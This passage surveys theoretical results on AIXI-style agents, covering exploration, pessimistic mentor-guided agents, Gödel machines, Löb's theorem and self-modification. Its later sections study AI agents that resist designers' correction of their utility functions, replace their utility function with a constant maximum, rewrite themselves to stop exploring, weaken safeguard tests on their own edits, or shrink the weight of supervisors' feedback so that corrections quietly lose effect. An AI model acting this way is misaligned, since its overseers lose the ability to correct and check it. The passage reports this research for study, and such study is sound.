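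The proof relies on a prior with finite entropy, so the agent can gain only a finite amount of information. If Inq could keep gaining substantial information from some expedition, it would complete that expedition infinitely often and learn an infinite amount. The expected information gain of every expedition therefore goes to zero. Once the agent can learn little from any experiment, its predictions must be accurate for every course of action up to its horizon, including those it rarely takes. The exploration probability also goes to zero, so exploring eventually loses the agent almost no reward.

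Cohen and colleagues tested a simplified Inq in grids with one reward dispenser, averaging over 50 runs. In a 10 × 10 grid, it performed about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling. In a 20 × 20 grid, it beat Thompson sampling. There, Thompson sampling often sampled an environment in which the dispenser was too far away to plan for, and then moved at random. The full Inq is incomputable. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no agent with an unbounded horizon can match Inq's guarantee.

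Simpler methods work in smaller classes of environments. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) shows that an agent that trusts its more favorable hypotheses is asymptotically optimal in finite or compact classes. Gradually reducing the rate of random actions is riskier in general environments. If something important is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t has a 1/2 chance of discovering it at the first of these steps, then 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. These probabilities add up to only 1, so the agent may never explore at the right moment. A fixed exploration rate, as in AIQI, avoids this problem but permanently loses some reward.

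### Exploring until something breaks

An agent in an inescapable trap still counts as asymptotically optimal, and its exploration may have led it there. Leike and colleagues remark that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case it contains a hidden treasure.

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a theorem. They assume that the agent's value in the true environment does not approach 1, the maximum, so there might always be something better to find. Under this assumption, for any given event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause the event or eventually stop having recurring opportunities to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

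The main step is to show that the agent tries everything. Suppose a recognizable situation keeps recurring, but the agent carries out some computable plan of m steps there only nine times. Another computable environment is identical except that the tenth attempt leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent would have the same history in that environment and never make the tenth attempt, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore carry out every such plan infinitely often in every such situation. If a plan has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and its chance of survival approaches zero as the attempts continue.

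A slightly weaker theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time tries everything in this way, even if its value can approach 1. An agent that takes random actions at a fixed rate also tries everything, since it eventually produces every finite sequence of actions.

The theorem does not specify how long destruction takes, and "incapacitated" covers very different outcomes. A robot with broken wheels and a working robot behind a permanent fence both count, because neither can drive off a cliff. Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity before it became unable to destroy itself. The theorem still shows that making an agent better at exploration does not solve the safety problem. It also makes AIXI's failure to be asymptotically optimal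 look more reasonable, since AIXI fails partly because it can decide that an experiment isn't worth the risk.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It lets the mentor choose its action with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn, and otherwise maximizes expected reward under its beliefs. If its effective horizon is bounded, its value eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. They tested it in a 10 × 10 grid in which traps gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor, and it deferred on about 7% of steps. But it can still walk into a trap if it acts on its own and wrongly expects a reward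 there.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that plans for the worst case. The agent takes its environment models in order from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

For example, suppose three models have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and β is 0.95. The agent uses the first two. If an untried action is worth 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, the action's worst case is 0.1. The agent therefore prefers a familiar action worth 0.6 in both, although the untried one has a higher expected value.

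To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one environment model and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. It asks when the mentor's value in this draw exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or when that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking goes to zero.

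They also prove a safety result. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. Nobody has to describe E to the agent. With a probability of at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time on its own. Here w(μ) is the starting weight of the true environment μ. The proof uses a second environment that is identical to μ until E happens and gives a reward of 0 forever afterwards, and c is its starting weight divided by w(μ). Before E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, the second environment stays on the agent's list, so any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

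The dogmatic prior also works through an imagined punishment that the agent never tests, but it keeps the agent on an arbitrary policy. Here the punishment discourages unprecedented events, and the mentor can still show the agent which new actions are worthwhile.

This protection requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ) is 0.01 and c is 0.001, β must be 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with more weight on μ. With a weight of 0.5, β can be 0.999995.

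The results also need several assumptions:

- The agent's models include the true environment and the mentor's policy.
- Rewards in the true environment never fall below some positive amount.
- The model class is rich enough to detect E within its limits on computation.
- The mentor will not cause E.

The last assumption is stronger than it may seem, because the theorem allows the mentor to cause E when the agent asks for help, possibly in a situation the mentor would never have reached alone. The agent does not simply imitate its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between rewards of 1 and 1/2, the agent will choose the higher reward more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. A mentor may also have avoided some danger only because it is complicated to get into, and may not recognize the danger when the agent gets close. Cohen and Hutter's agent is tractable only with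 very simple model classes.

### Approaching AIXI or the best policy

Suppose an agent can safely earn a reward of 0.5 per step or pull a lever once. The lever either gives a reward of 1 per step forever or breaks the agent, leaving it with 0.01 per step forever. The agent can find out which only by pulling the lever.

AIXI pulls the lever if its prior gives the good outcome a probability above about one half. A better approximation of AIXI follows that prior more closely, whether or not the prior is accurate about the lever. Inq eventually pulls the lever whether the lever is good or bad, because otherwise it would fall short of the optimum in environments where the lever is good. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably leave the lever alone unless its mentor pulls it, and may earn 0.5 forever when it could have earned 1. More computation can bring a program closer to any of these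 agents, but the designer still has to choose which one to approximate.

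## Agents that rewrite their own code

Each agent described so far runs one program for its whole life. Its predictions and beliefs improve, but the procedure that improves them stays the same, so any waste in that procedure is permanent. AIXItl's computation time per action, for instance, never falls. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

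### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The solver interacts with the environment and can be any existing method, good or bad, even AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for code that should replace some or all of the machine's software.

To reason about itself, the machine needs axioms that describe how each instruction changes memory, what the initial code is, which actions and inputs bring rewards or penalties, and what the designers assume about the environment. The axioms also define the utility function u, normally the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. The machine can store a full description of itself without circularity, because a program can print its own code.

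The searcher runs many small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs line by line. They can add lines only through a few fixed instructions, such as "add an axiom" or "apply a rule of inference", so every line is a valid theorem. Another instruction turns the present contents of memory into a theorem, which lets the machine use what it has observed. A proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite into a reserved part of memory. It succeeds if its proof ends with a statement of this form, for some time t that is still far enough ahead:

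u(run the rewrite at time t) > u(keep searching at time t)

The machine then runs the rewrite at time t.

The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques w according to their probabilities P(w). In phase i, it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2^(−i) for up to 2^i · P(w) steps. For example, a technique with probability 1/1024 that needs 5,000 steps succeeds in phase 23, by which time the searcher may have used almost 17 million steps. Unlike AIXItl, a Gödel machine can replace its searcher with a faster one if it can prove that the replacement is worthwhile.

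The machine doesn't always have to calculate the two utilities for such a proof, since it only has to show which is higher. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the new code. In another example, the solver is AIXItl, which earns no reward during its long set-up phase. If the axioms imply that pressing a certain lever always brings the maximum reward, a short proof shows that the machine should interrupt the set-up phase and start pressing the lever.

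### Why it need not approach AIXI

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine carries out is "globally optimal", meaning that running it has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one. This follows because the option "keep searching" includes every rewrite the searcher would find later. If a much better one were coming soon, waiting would have the higher utility, so the machine could not prove that running the current rewrite was better.

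Suppose the machine has a million steps left and its solver earns 0.3 per step. It has found a rewrite that earns 0.4 per step but deletes the searcher. If the searcher would find a program that earns 0.9 per step after another 100,000 steps, waiting earns an average of 0.1 · 0.3 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.84 per step, so the machine should wait. If the search would take another 900,000 steps, waiting earns an average of only 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.36. The rewrite that earns 0.4 is then globally optimal because the searcher is so slow, even though a program more than twice as good exists.

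The result also depends on the axioms, and consistent axioms can be false. If they wrongly imply that pressing the lever always yields reward, the machine may prove that it should delete everything except the code that presses the lever. If it records an observation that contradicts the axioms before doing so, its proof system becomes inconsistent, and the machine can prove any rewrite useful. Schmidhuber notes that axioms about probabilities avoid some of these problems, because an unlikely observation doesn't contradict them.

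The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some rewrites are useful but not provably so, and one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine can never prove any rewrite useful. Other useful rewrites may have proofs too long to find in time. A machine that finds no proof keeps its first solver permanently and uses part of its computing time on a fruitless search.

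The machine is therefore not guaranteed to converge to AIXI. Even if its axioms describe the environment with AIXI's mixture ξ, so that each rewrite increases its expected reward in ξ, the increases may stop well short of AIXI's value. Its expected reward might rise from 0.30 to 0.40 and then to 0.45, after which it finds no further rewrite that it can prove is an improvement.

Today's self-rewriting programs use tests instead of proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, discusses coding agents that edit their own codebases. Earlier systems of this kind mostly built on the versions that scored highest on software engineering benchmarks, on the assumption that these would also have the best successors. The paper identifies a mismatch between an agent's score and its potential for further self-improvement. A Gödel machine would avoid this mistake because its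 utility function counts the effects of all later rewrites, but it has to prove what those effects are.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Most useful rewrites would leave some proof searcher in place, and the new version would then make rewrites of its own. The old version can't examine all of these in advance. It needs a general argument, such as "my successor will act only on what it has proved, and whatever it proves is true". If the successor uses the same axioms A, the old version has to prove, within A, statements of the form

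if A proves S, then S is true

for conclusions S that it has not yet reached itself.

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, rules out a general proof within a consistent system A that whatever A proves is true. If A proves "if A proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then A also proves S. A therefore can't prove this conditional for "0 = 1", or for any other statement it can't prove outright. The machine can trust its successor's conclusion only if it could have proved that conclusion itself, so it can't rely on a general argument that whatever its successor proves is true.

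The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose A proves "if A proves S, then S is true", and add "S is false" to A as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that A does not prove S. It thereby proves its own consistency, since adding "S is false" to A leads to a contradiction only if A proves S. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so A proves S.

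Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in 2013. An agent "tiles" if it creates successors that keep its important properties and create such successors themselves. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that an agent reasoning by deductive logic can trust a chain of these successors only if it can prove that their conclusions will be true.

One way around the obstacle is to give each successor weaker axioms. System 0 is ordinary arithmetic. System 1 adds the assumption that whatever system 0 proves is true, system 2 adds the same assumption about system 1, and so on. An agent that uses system 5 can trust a successor that uses system 4, but the fifth successor uses system 0 and has no weaker system to give a successor of its own. Each successor, though meant to be an improvement, would also have less reasoning power than its predecessor.

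Schmidhuber anticipated the question of what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, and answered that the machine carries out the first rewrite only if it is provably useful in view of all the later ones. This is what the proof must establish, but Löb's theorem limits how many such proofs exist. The optimality theorem remains valid, and the machine can still approve a rewrite if it can work out in detail what the new code will do, or show that the old and new code will make the same later decisions. But it may have to reject changes that any programmer would consider harmless.

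The obstacle applies to agents that must prove their actions meet some criterion. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports that Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that it does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best given its original beliefs.

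### Three ways to value a rewrite

An agent that can rewrite itself may also be able to rewrite its goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) leave proofs aside and ask which changes an ideal agent would want to make. At each step, their agent chooses an ordinary action together with either its next policy or its next utility function. A utility function assigns each history a value between 0 and 1. They deliberately exaggerate the agent's power by allowing almost any change at any time. Ordinary learning doesn't count as a change of policy.

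The Q-value of an action then depends on two choices. The agent can judge the result by its current utility function uₜ or by the next one, uₜ₊₁. It can also assume that its current policy π will choose the later actions, or recognize that the next policy πₜ₊₁ will do so. Everitt and colleagues compare three combinations (here with values scaled to lie between 0 and 1):

- Hedonistic: the average of (1 − γ)uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)
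- Ignorant: the average of (1 − γ)uₜ + γV(π)
- Realistic: the average of (1 − γ)uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)

The ignorant and realistic agents use the same uₜ to evaluate all later steps too, whatever utility function the agent will have by then.

Their main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It is supposed to type moves, but a bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that is always 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that the agent's play is worth 0.6 per step by its original utility function. After the replacement, the agent would value every move equally and play carelessly, and its play would be worth 0.1 per step by the original function. The agent can enter the command without spoiling its current move.

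| Agent | Value of keeping the original function | Value of the replacement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.60 | 1.00 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.60 | 0.60 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.60 | 0.15 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent's 0.15 consists of 0.1 · 0.6 for the current step and 0.9 · 0.1 for all the later ones.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general version of each row. For a hedonistic agent, adopting a utility function that is always 1 is optimal after every history, whatever else the agent does. This remains true if the agent correctly predicts how it will behave afterwards. After the change, the agent may care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not mind being shut down. They leave open when each would happen.

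An ignorant agent gives the same estimate for a harmless change to itself as for a disastrous one. It therefore has no reason to make or avoid either, and may wreck itself by accident. This is to be expected of agents whose designers treated agent and environment as separate. AIXI's formula has the same flaw, since it assumes that AIXI will go on choosing well whatever happens to its hardware.

A realistic agent can still change its policy, but every policy it adopts acts as well as the original one, by the original utility function, on the histories that occur. Suppose a possible successor would act worse after some percept. The agent's beliefs give every percept a positive probability, so choosing this successor has a lower expected value than keeping the current policy, and an optimal agent never chooses it. The same argument applies to the successor's choice at the next step and to every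 later choice. Bad instructions for histories that can't occur do no harm, so a successor may contain them.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only if this strictly increases its value. The later theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily. The theorem does not assume a penalty for self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes, such as speeding up its code. The Gödel machine is one of the realistic agents. It may replace its utility function only if it can prove that the replacement is better according to the old one.

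Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had already used an equivalent of the realistic value function in 2011. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011), the environment can also read and write the agent's code, whereas in the model of Everitt and colleagues only the agent can change itself. The paper compares agents that seek reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge, all of which can tamper with their own inputs. The reward-seeking agent ends up behaving like an agent whose only task is to survive, because an agent that can give itself the maximum reward has little left to gain from the world but can still lose everything if something overwrites its code.

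### Limits of goal preservation

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent knows which of its actions change its code and that it optimizes exactly. A bounded agent does neither. Suppose it accepts any rewrite that lowers expected utility by at most 0.02, as measured by its current utility function. If two utility functions never differ by more than 0.01, the best policy for one is at most 0.02 worse than optimal under the other. The agent could therefore shift one hundredth of its utility function's weight from winning at chess to something else. If its rewrites are a thousand steps apart, discounting makes later rewrites almost irrelevant to each decision. After 100 such rewrites, each acceptable to the version that made it, the utility function gives no weight to chess.

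Exact goal preservation has disadvantages too. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent resists its designers' attempts to correct a badly chosen utility function. If the designers want its utility function to improve as it learns what they value, the agent may prefer to rewrite itself to stop learning. Even an agent that preserves its utility function may tamper with the percepts that the function evaluates.

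Exploration raises a similar problem. AIQI's guarantee of near-optimality depends on occasional random actions, which usually lower the reward an agent expects under its current beliefs. A realistic agent may therefore rewrite itself to stop exploring. If AIQI could edit its own code and judged edits as a realistic agent does, it might set its exploration rate τ to zero, and the convergence theorem would no longer apply.

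### When rewriting destroys the conditions for learning

An edit can preserve an agent's goal and increase its utility, yet leave it unable to learn reliably. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies this problem in a simpler setting than reinforcement learning. The agent receives labelled examples, drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and must predict the labels of new ones. It can change its learning procedure, its class of predictors, its architecture, its hardware or the rule by which it approves edits. Like a Gödel machine, it makes an edit once it has proved that the edit increases utility, but it considers only the immediate increase.

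The VC dimension of a class measures its capacity as the largest number of examples for which the class can produce every possible labelling. Suppose an agent separates two kinds of points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. With degree 9, the VC dimension is 10, so some polynomial fits any labelling of ten points. If the labels were decided by coin tosses, the agent could still fit all ten, but it would get half of all new points wrong on average. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit to its data can always find another edit that seems to help.

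Let G be the union of all the classes that the agent's rules could lead it to use. The main theorem is that G is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. "Learnable" means that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution of the data. The proof applies to G two standard results of learning theory, that a finite VC dimension guarantees such a number and that an infinite one rules it out.

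Limiting each version of the agent separately is not enough. Each version might contain only one predictor, and so have a VC dimension of 0, while the union of all versions has an infinite VC dimension.

A second theorem shows that an agent can reach this point by pursuing its utility. If some available edit always increases capacity without worsening the fit, the agent keeps making such edits until its capacity is unbounded. But the theorem assumes a utility function that directly rewards capacity, which comes close to assuming the result. Wang and colleagues reply that the first theorem doesn't depend on this assumption, and that any rule that allows unlimited growth can cross the boundary. The paper contains no experiments measuring how often real systems do so.

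A hypothesis class with infinite capacity can also allow learning in the sense that matters for AIXI. AIXI's class contains every program and so has infinite dimension, yet Solomonoff's predictor makes only a limited number of mistakes on any deterministic computable sequence. The limit grows with the length of the rule that generates the sequence, so no single limit holds for all rules, which is consistent with the theorem. An agent could therefore expand its hypothesis class and still learn if it gave complex additions less initial weight. Expanding the class is most dangerous for an agent that simply picks the hypothesis that best fits its data.

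Wang and colleagues propose accepting an edit only if it passes two tests:

1. The new class lies within a reference class, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K.
2. On a separate set of n validation examples, the new predictor's error rate is lower than the old one's by at least 2e + τ. Here e is the largest plausible difference between measured and true error rates in the reference class, and τ is a chosen margin.

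Since each of the two measurements may be wrong by up to e, an improvement of 2e + τ on the validation examples means a true improvement of at least τ. If the agent starts with an error rate of 0.30 and the best predictor in the reference class has an error rate of 0.10, then τ = 0.02 allows at most ten edits.

The second test can be strict. The value of e is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted risk that the estimate fails. With K = 20, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, e is about 0.048 if the unspecified constant factor is 1. An edit then has to lower the measured error rate by almost 12 percentage points. With a million examples, a reduction of about 3 points is enough.

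An agent that can also edit the tests may have a reason to weaken them, since they block changes that would increase its utility. Wang and colleagues therefore require that the tests stay fixed, or that every edit to them preserve the limit on capacity. They acknowledge that this does not fully solve the problem of how to protect the safeguards themselves. Their theorems also don't cover agents whose actions influence their data, which include every agent in the earlier sections.

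Capacity can also become too small. For example, an agent might have to learn a threshold k among the whole numbers, where numbers from k upwards get one label and smaller numbers get the other. An ordinary computer can learn this easily because the VC dimension is only 1. But an agent that has moved to hardware with a fixed number of memory states can distinguish only that many thresholds, and there are infinitely many.

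*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the same concern to human correction. Suppose an agent learns from both its task reward and its supervisors' feedback, and can change how much weight each receives. If following the feedback tends to lower its reward, edits that reduce the weight of feedback will look useful. If each edit halves that weight, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect after ten edits. The agent has not refused any correction and may perform as well as before on its usual task. In a small study with synthetic data, visible competence stayed nearly the same while corrections lost their effect.

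## What the mathematics requires of the reward function

The convergence proofs for AIXI and its approximations allow almost any environment, but they require every reward to lie within a fixed range, the discount weights to have a finite sum, and the agent to observe each reward. These conditions do not restrict what the rewards are for, so the theorems hold equally whether a robot is rewarded for washing plates or for breaking them.

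### Where the proofs use each condition

The proofs require returns to have a fixed range so that accurate predictions imply accurate values. They show that D, the largest difference between the probabilities that the agent's model and the true environment assign to any set of possible futures, goes to zero on the agent's own histories. If all returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy's values under the model and the true environment differ by at most D, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows, so the values converge too. If returns could be as high as 10 million, a D of one in a million would still allow the values to differ by 10.

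AIXI has a further problem with unlimited rewards. A program can specify a whole number n in roughly 2 log₂ n bits, so an environment that eventually gives a reward of 2ⁿ has a starting weight of around 1/n² and adds about 2ⁿ/n² to the expected reward. These contributions grow without limit as n increases, so their sum is infinite. If such environments exist for every action, all actions have infinite value and AIXI has no basis for choosing between them.

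Because the discount weights have a finite sum, an agent only has to look a limited number of steps ahead. Let Γₜ be the sum of all weights from step t onwards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those from step m onwards contribute at most Γₘ/Γₜ to the value at step t, or γ^(m−t) with geometric discounting. Leike and Hutter use this bound to show that an agent that knows its environment can compute an ε-optimal action. In Kim and Lee's proof for AIQI, the chain of inequalities ends with the term γ^L, which depends on both the fixed reward range and the discounting.

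Some theorems also need an effective horizon that stays bounded as the agent ages. Whether it does depends on the discount weights. These are the approximate numbers of steps after which the remaining rewards count for less than one hundredth:

| Weight of the reward at step t | Horizon at step 10,000 | Horizon at step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9^t | 44 | 44 |
| e^(−√t)/√t | 940 | 9,200 |
| 1/t² | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |

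A Bayesian mixture that includes the true environment can handle any of these, because its predictions become accurate for the agent's entire future. Other predictors may become accurate only for a fixed number of steps ahead, which a growing horizon eventually exceeds. The speed prior, which favors fast programs, has an even weaker guarantee. In environments that a program can estimate in polynomial time, the error in the agent's estimate of its own value goes to zero only on average over time, and only if the horizon is bounded.

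The theory weights each reward by the time step at which it arrives, which keeps an agent from changing its mind merely because time has passed. Suppose an agent instead divides each reward by 1 plus the delay until it arrives, and can have a reward of 0.6 at step 10 or 1 at step 11. At step 0 it prefers to wait, since 1/12 is more than 0.6/11. At step 10 it prefers the 0.6, since the later reward now counts for only 1/2. The claim that a Bayes-optimal agent carries out its plans depends on ruling out such reversals.

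Observation matters because the agent learns about rewards the same way it learns about everything else. AIXI compares environments by how well they predict percepts, which include rewards, and AIQI calculates its training data from the rewards it has received. If two environments differ only in something that never affects the agent's percepts, the agent cannot tell them apart, however long its history.

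### From rewards to utilities over histories

A utility function can assign a worth to an entire infinite history. Examples include the discounted sum of rewards and a measure of how much the agent has learned. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to every utility function that is non-negative and continuous.

Continuity means that a finite part of the history determines the utility to any desired precision. For every history and every ε > 0, there must be a step n such that all histories with the same first n steps have utilities within ε of each other. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, one n works for all histories, so n serves as an effective horizon. For a sum of rewards with γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps determine the utility to within 0.01. A continuous utility is also bounded, so continuity replaces the requirements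 of a fixed range and a finite sum of weights.

The utility function "1 if the button is never pressed, otherwise 0" fails the test. A program can read only finitely many steps, and however many pass without a press, the button may still be pressed later. The program can therefore never confirm that the utility is 1.

This need not matter if the agent alone controls the button, since it can choose not to press it. But the agent might have to start one of two machines, each of which runs a program and presses the button if the program halts. To choose well, the agent must know which program runs forever, and no simulation of fixed length can establish that.

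The problem also appears when we try to turn the utility into rewards. Let low(h) be the lowest utility of any history that begins with h, and let the reward at each step be the amount by which low(h) has risen. These rewards are never negative. If u is continuous, they add up to the utility of the whole history minus the initial value of low(h). For the button, low(h) is 0 after every finite history, because a press could always come next. The rewards therefore add up to 0 even if nobody ever presses the button and the true utility is 1.

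A continuous substitute could give the agent (1 − γ)γ^(k−1) for each step k before the first press. With γ = 0.99, a press at step 1,001 lowers the utility by only about 0.00004. An agent that optimizes exactly still tries to prevent that press, but a program that tolerates an error of 0.0001 has no reason to. Weights that shrink more slowly only postpone this point, because continuity implies that for every ε > 0 there is a step after which nothing can change the utility by more than ε.

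The usual definition of value avoids part of this difficulty by dividing by the remaining weight, so ε always applies to the agent's future rather than its whole life. A general utility function has no such rescaling, so a program that approximates it has to reduce its error as its history grows. Otherwise, the error will eventually be too large for the program to distinguish better actions from worse ones.

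Without continuity, there may be no best policy. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen, 2012) gives an example in which an agent receives a utility of 1 − 1/n if it first takes action b at step n, and 0 if it never takes b. Waiting one more step is always slightly better, so an agent that chooses the better option at every step waits forever and receives 0. Mennen suggests that such an agent should choose a policy at the start that comes within ε of the supremum of the attainable utilities, and then stick to it. With ε = 0.01, it could commit to taking b at step 101, but if it recalculated at that step, it would postpone again.

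### When probability goes missing

AIXI's mixture includes programs that stop producing output, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The amount by which the probabilities of the next percept fall short of 1, called the semimeasure loss, is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e

A utility function defined over infinite histories assigns no value to a history that ends, so designers have to decide what the missing probability means.

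If the semimeasure's missing probability is the probability that the agent's interaction with the world ends, a utility function can also assign utilities to finite histories. Wyeth and Hutter call this the death interpretation. The natural choice is then to count the rewards the agent received before the end.

The missing probability could also be plain ignorance. The world goes on, but some of the programs have stopped predicting it. The model then stands for a whole set of probability distributions, namely all those that give every event at least the probability that the model does. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate a policy by its lowest expected utility over this set. For a non-negative utility, this equals the Choquet integral

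∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, from b = 0 upwards

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability the model gives to a utility of at least b. Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to a utility of 1 and probability 0.2 to a utility of 0.2, and leaves 0.3 unassigned. If 0.2 is the lowest utility that is possible at all, every distribution in the set guarantees at least 0.2, and the integral is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6. If a utility of 0 is also possible, the missing 0.3 counts for nothing and the integral is 0.5 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.54.

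Whether stopping is interpreted as death or ignorance can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but with probability 1/2 the environment stops instead. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t). If stopping is death, always taking action 1 has value 1 and always taking action 2 has value 2/3. If stopping is ignorance, the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step, because the only possible rewards are 1 and 2. Always taking action 2 then has value 4/3, so the agent prefers it.

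If the designers add 0 to the list of possible rewards, the worst continuation gives zero reward and the value falls back to 2/3, even though this environment never gives a reward of 0. By a general theorem, when rewards are non-negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals AIXI's ordinary value under the recursive definition, which counts rewards received before the interaction ends.

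The Choquet integral also has an advantage in computability. If a program can approximate a continuous, non-negative utility from below, then a program can do the same for the optimal Choquet value in an AIXI-style mixture. Under the death interpretation, this approximation works if stopping is never better than the worst way of continuing. It can fail if future rewards can be negative, because an agent that stops keeps its present total, which may be more than it would have after continuing. Reversing the sign of non-negative rewards typically gives a value that a program can approximate only from above.

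Negative rewards are less damaging if the program may revise its estimates both up and down. With geometric discounting, it can ignore everything after step m and gradually increase m, so that the resulting error shrinks towards zero. The value is then still limit-computable, although Leike and Hutter's proof does not cover this case because it requires totals that only rise. Approximation from below is more useful for AIXItl, whose candidate programs must prove that they never overstate their value.

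Neither interpretation of the semimeasure loss, as a chance of death or as ignorance, is fully convincing. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the loss tends to match a real chance of death. A destroyed robot might instead correspond to a program that outputs blank percepts forever, in which case no probability would be missing. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. A designer could instead normalize the mixture, which in effect ignores programs that have stopped predicting, but they see no canonical way to do this.

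### When death counts as zero

Shifting the reward range from 0 to 1 by a constant c changes no choice in an environment that always produces another percept, because it adds c to the value of every policy. Kim and Lee's theorems concern only such environments. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) show in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the constant matters if the environment can stop. They prove that, for an agent that maximizes value, missing probability is equivalent to a chance of entering a state where the reward is 0 forever. Adding c to all the other rewards leaves that 0 unchanged, so it can change which policy has the highest value.

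For example, let γ be 0.9. A safe option pays 0.2 at every step forever, so its value is 0.2. A risky option gives the agent a 0.5 chance of surviving each step and pays 0.5 when it does. Its value is

0.1 · (0.5 · 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5² · 0.5 + 0.9² · 0.5³ · 0.5 + …) = 0.025 / 0.55 ≈ 0.045

so the agent chooses the safe option. If the designers subtract 1 from every reward, the safe option pays −0.8 forever and the risky one pays −0.5 for as long as the agent lasts. The values become −0.8 and about −0.045, and the agent chooses the risky option.

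The agent receives the constant c only while it is alive, so the constant changes a policy's value by c times the expected share of the discounted future in which the agent survives. That share is 1 for the safe option and 1/11 for the risky one. The agent's preference therefore switches from the safe option to the risky one once the designers subtract more than 0.17 from each reward, even though every reward is still positive at that point.

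| Change to the rewards | Safe option | Risky option | Immediate death | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.045 | 0 | Safe option |
| Subtract 0.18 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0 | Risky option |
| Subtract 1 | −0.800 | −0.045 | 0 | Immediate death |
| Subtract 1 and count death as −1 | −0.800 | −0.955 | −1 | Safe option |

Martin and colleagues prove the extreme cases for AIμ, the agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, AIμ avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative and such an action is available, AIμ takes it.

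The last row of the table fixes this by including death in the model explicitly and shifting its reward along with the rest. The Choquet integral does this automatically. If the shift lowers the worst possible reward from 0 to −1, the missing probability counts as −1 instead of 0. An agent that treats the missing probability as ignorance and assumes the worst therefore makes the same choice wherever the designers put the zero. But its choice still depends on the worst reward in the list, as the perilous environment showed.

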